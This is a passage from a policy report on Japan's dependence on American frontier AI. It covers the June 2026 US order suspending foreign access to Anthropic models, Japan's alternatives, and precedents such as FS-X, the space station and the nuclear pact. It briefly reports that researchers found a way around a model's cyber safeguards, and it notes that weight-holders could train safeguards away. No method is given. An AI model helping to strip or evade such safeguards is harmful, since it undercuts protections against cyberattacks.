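The effects of a cut-off would depend on how much Washington withdrew. If officials lost only American frontier models, they would still have tsuzumi 2, Takane and PLaMo for routine work, as long as the Digital Agency kept them available after the trial. Engineers could put a stronger open-weight model on Japanese machines within weeks. Programmers and scientists would notice the difference most, along with the teams defending power grids and banks, because attackers might still have the newest models.

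Japan would probably then run short of computing power. SoftBank's chips already have users, and the companies that had been renting AI from American data centres would all want Japanese capacity at once. The government would have to decide who got priority. It could reserve capacity for defence, hospitals and critical infrastructure, but many ordinary businesses would have to wait or pay much more.

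Losing American cloud services as well would be far worse, since many Japanese organisations keep their data and everyday software there. Such a cutoff would also hurt American companies, and it seems unlikely between allies. A halt to chip exports would do less immediate damage. The GPUs already in Japan would keep running, but they would age and fail, and Noetra's 27,500 GPUs would never arrive if the halt came before delivery. Chitose could not replace them in time. For a Japanese negotiator, a guaranteed supply of chips could therefore be as valuable as guaranteed access to a model.

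With this capacity, Japan could keep its government and most important services running on AI that is months or years old, and it would have good tools for translation and some industrial work. It could not compete with the United States to build AGI. Noetra's data centre will not change that when it opens in 2028, because its purpose is to make robots useful.

The size of the budget doesn't show how much of this the government intends as insurance, because it would spend much the same amount if it cared only about selling robots. SoftBank, Sony and Honda also have commercial reasons to want public money for AI. The Digital Agency's purchases in fiscal 2027 will be more informative. If officials prefer Claude in the blind tests and the agency pays for a Japanese model anyway, the government will have accepted worse AI for the sake of independence.

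## The June 2026 American restrictions on access to frontier models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the controls lasted until 30 June. This is the closest thing to a test of how secure Japan's access to American frontier AI is, though Japan had had little time to rely on either model.

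### How Japan gained access to Mythos

In April Anthropic unveiled an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Access went at first to large American technology companies and a few others, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). By mid-May several American banks had the model too, while Japan's three largest banks were still waiting, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026).

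The Japanese government sought access through its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who is also responsible for financial services. On 12 May Katayama told the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that allies should respond in concert to AI cyber threats, and Bessent agreed, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Bessent said Japan would get Mythos in about two weeks, but it took about three. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

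The Japanese government and some financial institutions were among those with access to Mythos. Katayama would not name the institutions, but Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* had reported in May that MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho were trying to get the model. The government did not disclose whether any companies outside finance, such as electricity or water companies, had access. Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, urged the government to extend access to all critical infrastructure.

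The banks had contracts with Anthropic, and the Japanese government paid nothing towards them. But according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript of 2 June, Katayama described Anthropic as private "at least in principle, even if the government is taking a leading role". Japan's access therefore depended on an understanding between two finance ministries as well as on the commercial contracts. Ten days before another American department issued the order, Katayama thanked the Americans for honouring the commitment.

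### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has safeguards that block dangerous cyber tasks, so the company offered it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted Glasswing partners could use it. Organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview qualified for Mythos 5, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), so the Japanese participants presumably qualified too.

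Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, already Saturday morning in Tokyo, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend foreigners' access to both models. The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for Americans as well. Its other models stayed available.

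The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. An official blamed the restrictions on the company's response to it, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws without any such method. If so, the order denied allies a capability that a Chinese model already offered. The government may still have feared that the method would unlock more than Amazon's researchers had found.

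On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order, allowing organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 names, including many of the largest American companies, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that it also included government agencies. A Japanese engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 while the Japanese government was still waiting for it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

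The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, including in Japan | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, including in Japan | American organisations, with partners abroad to follow |

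Users in Japan regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but the date for Mythos 5 is less certain. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to partners abroad. The next day the company announced that access to both models had been restored, but it gave no separate date for Japan or any other country.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions of American export law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Japan isn't one of those countries, but the order covered Japanese users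 too. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. An official in Tokyo who sends a question to a model in an American data centre receives an answer but never the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none.

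The department's best argument is probably that remote users could extract some of a model's technology without seeing its weights. They could do this through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners in the United States exclude finished programs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

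An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and members of Congress questioned it. In a letter of 18 June, they asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk and whether it had consulted other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

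Without such a review, the State Department and the Pentagon, which manage the alliance with Japan, had no formal opportunity to object on Japan's behalf. Japan's understanding was with the Treasury, but the Commerce Department issued the order. After the suspension, Katayama posted that the understanding between the two finance ministries had not changed. That may well have been true, but the understanding had not prevented the suspension.

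### What Japan lost

Japan's immediate loss was small. On 16 June Katayama told reporters that Japan was still setting up a testing environment for Mythos, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. Ordinary Japanese users lost Fable 5, but they had used it for only three days and could go back to Anthropic's older models.

Japan may have kept the older Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover it. Heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some companies in Glasswing still had it after 12 June, while the European Union's cyber security agency lost access. On 16 June a reporter asked a question that assumed Japan could still use Mythos, and Katayama did not correct the assumption, but this is only weak evidence that Japan kept the preview.

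Japan's official account of the Evian summit left out the restrictions, but Katayama discussed them openly the day before the leaders' lunch on AI. The minister said that Washington had not yet given a precise official explanation and should, and also worried that the models' three days of worldwide release might have increased the risk of attacks on Japan. Macron complained at the summit that American AI might be shut off, whereas Katayama wanted to know whether the models had been too dangerous to release.

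Katayama then suggested that if the US government controlled what information came out about the models, Japan would be satisfied with being treated "on a most-favored basis". In trade agreements, the phrase means terms as good as those any other country gets. The request is modest, because Japan would have no veto and no guarantee of information, only a promise that no other ally would do better. The remark is weak evidence of what Japan would demand in an AGI negotiation, because it was an answer at a press conference and concerned information rather than access. But it fits Tokyo's habit of asking Washington for good treatment without challenging its right to decide.

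### Japan and the other allies

Japan had fairly good access before the order. Katayama said Japan had been able to start testing earlier than other countries, and two ministers had personally arranged its access. But Katayama also mentioned an earlier American disclosure about access for the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which Japan does not belong. Japan's access therefore seems to have been behind that of the Five Eyes countries and perhaps slightly ahead of that of some European countries.

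Japan's good relations with the Treasury brought it no visible advantage once the order came. Lutnick exempted no ally, and all the organisations reported to have regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. Access to Fable 5 returned everywhere at the same time. If Japan kept access to Mythos Preview, it did better than the EU's cyber security agency, but so did some private companies.

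### Other suppliers and Sakana AI

The Japanese government first turned to Anthropic's American competitors. In May, OpenAI had promised to give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber "in coordination with the U.S. government", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript of 29 May. On 16 June Katayama wanted to speed up testing with a second company, apparently OpenAI. Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool* reported that eight days later the minister met executives from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and announced that the three megabanks could use a Google tool. According to the Financial Services Agency, Google planned a worldwide release at the end of July for CodeMender, which finds software flaws and writes the repairs.

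*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that Katayama thought Google had an advantage because it already ran data centres in Japan. But American law would still bind Google there. Having three suppliers would help the banks if one company's model failed or its safeguards broke, but it would help much less against an order from Washington. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, which showed that the government could restrict a model without issuing an export order.

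In late June the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a partly Japanese alternative, Fugu, which coordinates several existing models. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fugu matches Fable 5 on benchmarks, although Sakana did not train a frontier model of its own. This is impressive for a company with far less computing power than Anthropic. It suggests that Japanese users could, within weeks, replace much of what they had lost, at least for the kinds of work the benchmarks measure.

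Fugu's results are less reassuring for cyber defence. Fable 5 deliberately blocks many cyber security tasks, so matching it on benchmarks does not show that a system can find hidden flaws as well as Mythos 5 can. Fugu also depends on other developers' models, and if the best of them were American, Washington could weaken Fugu by restricting those too. Sakana could use open-weight models instead, which would make Fugu much better insurance against such restrictions, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

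### Plans that were already under way

The second Basic Plan came two weeks after the controls ended, but its idea of AI sovereignty and its cyber defence programme both predated the order. According to Amari, Project YATA-Shield was under way before Japan's bank regulators issued an emergency directive on 22 May. Prime Minister Takaichi gave instructions that month on concrete measures against Mythos-assisted attacks, after receiving a proposal from Taira.

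Taira had also predicted, in the May Jiji Press interview *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*, that developers would stop making the most dangerous models public and would offer them only to trusted partners. Taira said Japan must not be left out and should work with like-minded countries to "enhance our negotiating power". In July, the cabinet also called for more negotiating power.

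Japan had already been excluded in April, when Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos, and it waited almost two months for access. That experience explains the plans better than the June order does. Only a comparison of drafts from before and after 12 June could show how much the order changed the wording.

### Britain's early access for testing

In October several news organisations reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had assessed them. The institute tests frontier models for safety before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute would keep early access after close work with the US government, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Narayan said it had received Google's unreleased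 Gemini 4 Argon.

The reports and the minister's statement can both be true, since Washington may have asked for a restriction and then changed its mind. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and has perhaps the best public testing institute in the world, yet it had to negotiate to keep its access. Its expertise probably helped, because British tests can reveal dangers that American officials want to know about. Japan's institute will have less to offer until it has more staff and experience.

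Access to a model would not give Japan everything its developer discovers with it, so Japan would also need a separate promise about sharing such findings. Suppose an American company found a serious weakness in a common form of encryption with its AI, and American officials asked the company to keep the details within a small group. Japanese banks and ministries might depend on the same encryption, so Japan would want to hear about the weakness as early as American agencies did.

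### An unreliable supplier or a short emergency

The case that allies cannot count on access rests mostly on how the US government acted. It cut off every foreign user without warning, on legal grounds that concerned China and Russia. Japan had signed the Pax Silica Declaration and had received the Treasury's help only days before, but it got neither an exemption nor an early explanation. Washington first restored Mythos 5 to American organisations. That choice is especially strong evidence, because officials were by then approving users one by one and could have included a Japanese ministry or bank.

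Defenders of the American decision can reply that officials were dealing with an emergency. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported, from a copy of Lutnick's letter, that they feared hostile intelligence agencies would use the models. The complete shutdown was partly a technical accident, since Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, and Americans lost the models too. It was natural for an American government to help the operators of American critical infrastructure first, and four days later it lifted the controls for everyone.

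On this view, formal membership of an AGI project would have protected Japan. The project could have vetted and approved its Japanese users in advance, so nobody would have needed to cut off their access to stop a Chinese spy. This is plausible, but only if the agreement bound the whole US government. The Japanese institutions in Glasswing already belonged to a programme for trusted partners, and the order covered them anyway. A copy of the weights in Japan would be stronger protection, although American export rules might still restrict how Japan used it.

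The emergency explanation better accounts for why the order began and how quickly it ended. While it was in force, allies had no special status and had to wait behind American users, which fits the explanation based on unreliable access better. A Japanese negotiator could accept both explanations and ask for advance notice, a named list of Japanese users and a time limit on any emergency restriction.

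Ministers cannot judge from a single 18-day suspension how likely a permanent cut-off is. Japan had hardly begun to use Mythos, so the episode also doesn't show how the Japanese government would behave if its ministries and power grids depended on a model that the US government switched off. With AGI, the US government would have more reason to fear misuse and might keep its restrictions much longer. It would also have more to lose by cutting off Japan if the project depended on Japanese data centres or chip materials.

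## Terms Japan accepted in earlier joint technology projects

Japan's older projects are better evidence of how it behaves once it depends on a shared technology than the brief suspension of June 2026. Since the 1980s Japan has developed a fighter from an American design, joined the International Space Station, obtained American consent to reprocess nuclear fuel and chosen Britain and Italy as partners for its next fighter. Each time, it gave up some control in exchange for technology, materials or money it lacked.

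### The FS-X fighter

In the mid-1980s Japan planned to design its own fighter to replace the ageing F-1. American officials began trying to dissuade it in the summer of 1985, as Lorell recounts in *Troubled Partnership* (1995), a history from the research organisation RAND. They wanted Japanese aircraft to work easily with American ones, and they thought a new design would waste money that Japan could spend on the alliance. They also worried that a Japan able to build its own advanced weapons might follow a more independent security policy.

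Under American pressure, Japan agreed in 1987 to modify the American F-16 instead of designing a new fighter. Trade disputes had turned much of Congress against Japan, and a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. A November 1988 agreement required Japan to pay for the whole programme and gave American companies 40 percent of the development work.

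Congress attacked the deal in early 1989, just after George H. W. Bush became president. Critics thought the United States was giving away aerospace technology to its toughest economic rival. The Commerce Department shared many of their concerns, while the Pentagon defended the agreement it had negotiated. Bush kept the deal but told Japan it needed "clarifications".

Washington wanted a guarantee that American companies would also get 40 percent of the production work, although development had not started, and it wanted firmer rights to Japanese technology. It also refused to hand over the source code for the F-16's flight-control computer, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. Without code its engineers could read and change, Japan could either let General Dynamics, the F-16's maker, write the new software while a few Japanese engineers watched,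 or write its own with little American help.

Many officials in Tokyo were furious because Japan had already given up its own design and signed a contract to pay for someone else's. A group of LDP politicians wanted to leave the programme. The foreign ministry argued that the alliance mattered more than an aircraft, and in late April Japan accepted nearly all of the conditions. Congress then passed further restrictions, which Bush vetoed. In September the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

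The agreement also gave the United States access to Japanese technology. American companies would receive, free of charge, whatever Japan developed from F-16 data. They would have to pay for technology that Japan had developed by itself, which at first meant only four electronic systems, including the radar. The worst dispute was over the wing. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had paid to develop a method for making much of a carbon-fibre wing as a single piece, and it wanted General Dynamics to pay for using the method in other aircraft. Washington temporarily stopped sending F-16 data. The Japanese government eventually paid Mitsubishi so that the Americans could have the technology free.

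An AGI project could easily cause the same dispute. If a Japanese robot maker improved an American model with data from its own factories, the company would regard the improvement as Japanese, while American officials might treat it as derived from the original model and expect to receive it for free.

The United States benefited more from the money than from the technology. Its companies received about $1.2 billion of development work, and under a 1996 production agreement they would receive about $4.1 billion more if Japan built all 130 planned aircraft, according to *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By then the American air force and defence companies generally thought the Japanese wing and radar too expensive to produce, though Lockheed, which had bought the F-16 business, was using some Japanese tooling techniques elsewhere.

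Even the 40 percent American share was hard to define. During development, a $100,000 contract counted as ¥13 million when a dollar bought ¥130 but only ¥11 million when it bought ¥110, so a stronger yen shrank the American share unless American companies got more work. The production agreement solved this by fixing the rate at ¥110 and listing the parts that American companies would make. A share of an AGI project would need a similar definition, since 5 percent of the budget could be very different from 5 percent of the computing time or the votes.

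Japan wrote its own flight-control software. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), American officials considered this software the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight, and the prototype flew about two years later than planned. Japanese engineers also redesigned the wing and many other parts, producing what Lorell calls a virtually all-new fighter. The Americans had withheld only about 5 percent of the 10,550 items in the F-16 data package, but each refusal gave the engineers an excuse to develop something themselves, as they had wanted to do from the start.

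Japan's engineering work won back some of the independence it had lost in the negotiations. GAO expected the programme to make Japan less dependent on American suppliers for later aircraft. But the aircraft, renamed the F-2, was expensive, and Japan bought only 94 for service. Japan's engineers could also take their time and their own government paid for everything, neither of which would be true of Japan's role in an AGI project.

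### The International Space Station

Japan wanted a lasting place in human spaceflight without building its own crewed spacecraft. It showed interest in the space station when the head of NASA visited in 1984 and 1985, according to the preamble to the station agreement on a Government of Canada website. Japan signed a first agreement in 1988 and a revised one, which added Russia, in 1998. Its main contribution is a laboratory called Kibo, whose parts reached the station in 2008 and 2009.

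*Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) says the negotiators had to decide whether to treat the station legally as one object or as a collection of national ones. They chose to have the partners register their parts separately. *Politics of the International Space Station* explains that each partner has jurisdiction over the parts it registers and over its own nationals aboard. Under patent law, an invention made in Kibo, Japan's module, counts as made in Japan.

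Japan controls the Kibo laboratory but depends on the rest of the station for power and cooling. In return for these, it gave the United States 46.7 percent of Kibo's space for experiments and Canada 2.3 percent, and kept 51 percent. Japan also has 12.8 percent of the crew time, power and other shared resources for research outside the Russian part of the station, while the United States has 76.6 percent.

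The United States leads the International Space Station project. The space agencies try to agree on major decisions, but NASA chairs the senior board and can decide alone if they can't reach agreement. Japan has more authority over what happens in Kibo, its own module. In the 1980s the Pentagon wanted the option of doing military research on the station, which worried the other partners. Under the compromise, each partner judges whether a proposed use of its own module is peaceful. Japan can therefore keep military research out of Kibo but not out of the American laboratory.

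As a partner in the International Space Station, Japan received less technology than might be expected. The partners exchange the data they need to make their modules fit together and work safely, and each can apply its own export controls. Japanese engineers learned a great deal about connecting to American systems, but NASA did not have to teach them how to build those systems.

The American commitment was shaky at times. In June 1993 the House of Representatives saved the space station by a single vote. Japan later agreed to build NASA a module with a large centrifuge for biology experiments, in exchange for launching Kibo on the space shuttle. NASA cancelled the module in 2005, after Japan had spent years on it and done much of the work. NASA still launched Kibo as agreed, but the centrifuge module became a museum exhibit.

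Japan has nevertheless stayed in the International Space Station programme and has committed to it until 2030. In 2024 it made a similar exchange, promising NASA a pressurised Moon rover in return for two places for Japanese astronauts on lunar landings. It evidently thinks this kind of junior partnership is worth the money. But it may have stayed partly because it had few other ways to send people into orbit without its own crewed spacecraft.

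### Reprocessing nuclear fuel

Reprocessing separates plutonium from used nuclear fuel for reuse in reactors. Because plutonium can also be used in bombs and Japan's fuel came largely from the United States, Washington claimed a say in what happened to the fuel. A 1968 pact required Japan to get American permission before operating a reprocessing plant or sending used fuel to France or Britain, according to Associated Press' *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987).

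In 1977 the American government held up the opening of a reprocessing plant that Japan had built at Tokai with French technology, because President Jimmy Carter had turned against reprocessing. After months of talks, it let Japan reprocess up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. The plant's operators, like the users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, depended on an American policy that had changed after they made their plans.

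Japan therefore wanted permission that would last. In the agreement that took effect in July 1988, the United States gave its consent in advance for 30 years, so Japan no longer had to ask each time. The consent covered reprocessing, transfers and storage as long as Japan continued to meet the criteria in American law, according to President Reagan's message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987).

In return, Japan accepted the stricter standards Congress set for nuclear trade in 1978. These included international inspection of all its nuclear activities, tighter protection of plutonium against theft, and American rights over more of the material in its plants. The United States could also suspend its consent to prevent a serious increase in the risk of nuclear proliferation or a threat to its own security. The two governments agreed that any suspension should occur only in extreme circumstances,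 be decided at the highest level, and last no longer than necessary.

The agreement made Japan's use of American material more secure, but the United States did not share the most sensitive technology. The agreement's text, on the website of NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, defines this as unpublished data important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. Japan had to get such technology elsewhere or develop it.

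Several American officials thought the terms were too generous. Milhollin told Congress in *Testimony* (1988) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the agreement. GAO concluded that it did not comply with American law, because Congress had expected officials to use their approval rights to check for risks as they arose. The agreement went ahead, so Japan's legal security depended on an administration willing to defend an unusually generous reading of the law.

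Japan has had more trouble using the permission than getting it. Its large plant at Rokkasho was supposed to open in 1997, but by August 2024 its owner had postponed completion 27 times. Meanwhile, Japan built up a large stock of plutonium, most of it held in Britain and France, and the size of the stock made other governments uneasy. Foreign Minister Taro Kono said in 2018 that Japan must reduce the stock, but he also called the agreement the foundation of the country's nuclear industry, according to Associated Press (2018).

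Japan's nuclear agreement with the United States continued after its 30-year term because neither government asked to change it. Either can now end it with six months' notice, according to The Japan Times (2018). Japan remains the only country without nuclear weapons that may reprocess used fuel under such an agreement. Tokyo could have asked for another long fixed term, but new talks might have drawn attention to its plutonium and led to worse terms.

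### A fighter with Britain and Italy

The United States had been Japan's main foreign source of major weapons for more than sixty years, as Rubinstein notes in *Japan's Future Fighter Program and the U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2019). When Japan began planning a successor to the F-2, it at first expected American help again. In December 2020 the defence ministry chose Lockheed Martin to support Japanese-led development of the fighter, subject to US government export permission.

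Two years later Japan joined Britain and Italy in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which aims to put a new fighter into service in 2035. A Japanese official gave the timetable as the first reason for preferring Britain's BAE Systems to Lockheed Martin, according to The Diplomat (2022). Britain needed to replace its Typhoon fighters at about the same time as Japan its F-2s. Jiji Press reported in *日英、戦闘機の機体共通化へ F2後継、コストを抑制* (2022) that the two countries also wanted similar range, size and stealth, and that the British were willing to share information.

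Freedom to modify the aircraft also mattered a great deal. In July 2020, more than two years before the announcement, Kono, then defence minister, named it and cost as the two main issues in the search for a partner, according to Overt Defense's *Development of F-2 Replacement To Emphasize Freedom Of Modification* (2020). Officials therefore did not invent this reason later. Japan also flies the American F-35, and Sadamasa Oue, a retired Japanese air force general, told Domino Theory, "We have no freedom to modify the F-35".

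Italy, Japan and the UK founded the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) on the principles of equal rights, equal investment, and national freedom of action and modification, according to *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025). If an enemy introduces a new missile, a country with this freedom can change its aircraft's sensors or add a weapon of its own without waiting for a foreign government or manufacturer. Janes reports that the three countries are to divide the work according to their financial and technical contributions, and that all three sit on the steering committee that directs the programme.

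Japan had to relax its long-standing restrictions on arms exports to become an equal partner, because Britain and Italy wanted to sell the aircraft abroad to reduce its cost. In March 2024 the cabinet decided to allow exports of the finished fighter to other countries so that Japan could contribute on the same footing as its partners, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2024). The cabinet must still approve each sale separately. Hughes (2026), in *Japan's Defence Industrial Strategy and Fighter Aircraft Production*, sees the programme as part of Japan's effort to become a first-rank arms producer, which helps explain why it was willing to make this politically difficult change.

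Japan has also learned from GCAP that equal partners can be unreliable. In July 2025 the three ministers hoped to sign a major contract by the end of that year, UK Defence Journal reported. They missed the date because British funding was late. Britain provided the money on the day the programme's funds were due to run out, according to Kington's *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (2026). A £4.6 billion development contract followed in July 2026, according to Kington's *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (2026).

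The contract went to Edgewing, a joint company of the three countries' aircraft industries. By October 2026 it had opened an engineering site in Turin, and British and Japanese sites were to follow within months (West (2026), in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*). The aircraft has not flown, so it is too early to judge it. Shephard's *GCAP remains bright spot in UK rearmament efforts as international prospects widen* reports that other countries might join. New members would bring money, but they would also want a share of the work and a say in the design.

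Choosing other partners did not damage the alliance. The Pentagon publicly supported the programme in December 2022, and Japan still buys F-35s and works with the United States on drones. Japan can apparently turn down an American role in an important project if the result still strengthens the allies. Refusing to join an American AGI project would be a bigger step, especially if Washington saw it as the centre of its security policy.

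### The terms side by side

| Project | Access to core technology | Freedom to modify | Share of work or resources | Voice in decisions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-X | Most F-16 data, but no flight-control source code | Wide in practice | About 60 percent for Japan, which paid all the costs | Japan ran the programme, but Washington decided what to release | Possible, but at a high cost to the alliance |
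| Space station | What Japan needed to connect and run Kibo | Japan controls Kibo, but not the shared systems | 12.8 percent of shared resources and 51 percent of Kibo's experiment space | Consensus, with NASA deciding if it fails | One year's notice |
| Nuclear agreement | Fuel and equipment, but no sensitive technology | Japan may reprocess within agreed conditions | Japan runs its own plants | Washington can suspend its consent in extreme cases | Six months' notice since 2018, but conditions on American material continue |
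| GCAP | Shared among the partners | A founding principle | In proportion to contributions | An equal seat on the steering committee | Easiest between phases, since each phase needs new approval |

In the three projects with the United States, Japan accepted American leadership or an American veto, and it went without some of the most valuable technology. It cared more about secure use of the part it relied on, whether that was a laboratory, a reprocessing plant or an aircraft its engineers could modify. It asked for full freedom to modify the aircraft only in GCAP, where its partners were closer to its size and wanted the same freedom.

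Japan's terms may also have become more demanding. It reluctantly accepted the American conditions of 1989 but refused similar limits on a fighter for the 2030s. Two fighters are too few to establish a trend, and the circumstances differed. In 1987 the United States was pressing Japan hard over trade, and no other country was offering to develop the aircraft as an equal partner.

American commitments were most likely to change when one part of the government disliked a promise another part had made. Congress and the Commerce Department reopened the Pentagon's fighter deal, much as the Commerce Department overrode the Treasury's understanding with Japan in June 2026. The nuclear agreement lasted better. It had a fixed term and specified when the United States could suspend its consent, and Congress had already had a formal chance to block it.

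All four projects went ahead, so they can't show what terms would have made Japan refuse to take part. The nearest thing to a refusal is Lockheed Martin's loss of its role in the new fighter, where the timetable mattered as well as the terms.

### How AGI differs

The FS-X experience would be hard to repeat with AI because the technology changes so quickly. Almost five years passed between the first American approach and the start of FS-X development, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a negotiation ended. Japan's engineers also needed years to turn the F-16 into something of their own, but the F-16 remained useful throughout. If an American project improved its AI every few weeks, a Japanese team that spent two years rewriting a withheld component would finish with a very old system.

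American officials reviewed thousands of F-16 drawings and documents, released most of them, edited some and withheld a few. They cannot sort a model's weights in the same way, because nobody can remove a dangerous ability as cleanly as they can withhold a document. A project could give Japan a version with safeguards, like Fable 5, but a government that held the weights could try to train the safeguards away. Washington would therefore have a strong reason to keep the weights and offer Japan access over the internet.

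None of the four technologies could have made Japan unnecessary to the United States. However good the F-2 was, the United States still needed its bases in Japan, and American officials who treated Japan badly would have to deal with it again the following year. This gave Japan some protection even when the written terms were poor. Decisive AI could remove that protection, and a clause requiring notice or consultation might then be worth little. If AI turned out to be powerful but not decisive, the earlier projects would be a better guide.

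A private American company may be more willing than the US government to share technology with Japan, but it cannot guarantee access, because the government can restrict what it shares. General Dynamics was often more accommodating than the government. It readily accepted Japanese radar and wing technology because it wanted the contract, and its managers later complained that the official limits on sharing data were too strict, but it still needed an export licence. IBM also licensed valuable technology to Rapidus for commercial reasons. An AI company might likewise argue for better terms for Japanese customers, but in June 2026 Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department.

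The US air force had paid for the F-16 and knew what was in it, but private laboratories have developed frontier AI models largely with their investors' money. An American government that took over or hired these companies would have to agree with them on who owned the models before it could promise Japan much.

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is good evidence of the terms Japan wants in a joint project, but a much weaker guide to what it could get in an American AGI project. Japan could choose Britain and Italy as its GCAP partners because they had good aircraft industries and needed a similar fighter at the same time. No country outside the United States and China can now offer a comparable partnership in frontier AI.

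The space station is a more useful precedent for data centres because Japan has jurisdiction over its own module, Kibo. Forethought's design would put half of the project's computers outside the United States, and Japan could ask for the same jurisdiction over those on its territory. It could then decide who entered the building and perhaps refuse certain uses there. But Kibo depends on power from the rest of the station, and a Japanese data centre would depend on American weights and updates. Jurisdiction would be worth much more if the agreement also required that the model keep running during a dispute.

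Of the earlier agreements, the nuclear one is the closest match for AI. Like advanced AI, plutonium has peaceful uses but could do enormous harm in the wrong hands, and the United States wanted to stop it from reaching others without cutting off an ally. It gave Japan consent in advance under agreed security standards and kept a narrow right to suspend that consent. Japanese users of American AI had no similar arrangement in June 2026. An AI agreement could set rules for protecting a model and require a decision by the president before the United States suspended access for approved Japanese users.

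The comparison with plutonium works much better if Japan holds the model's weights. Plutonium in a Japanese store stays there when Washington withdraws its consent, so the two governments have time to argue, whereas an American company can end access to an online model in minutes. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory was using a model to design medicines or to improve the model itself. Plutonium remains useful for decades, which made a 30-year promise valuable. Consent to use one AI model might be worthless within a year, so Japan would need an agreement that covered future models.

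## What Japan could bargain with and what security Washington would require

To get American consent that covers future models, Japan would have to offer something Washington wants and convince it that Japan can protect secrets. The best it can offer is a handful of materials and machines that chipmakers need to make the most advanced AI chips. Its security laws have long been weak, and the government is still strengthening them.

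### The chip supply chain

ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip, but Japanese companies supply much of what is used in and around those machines.

| Product | Main Japanese companies | Japanese share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
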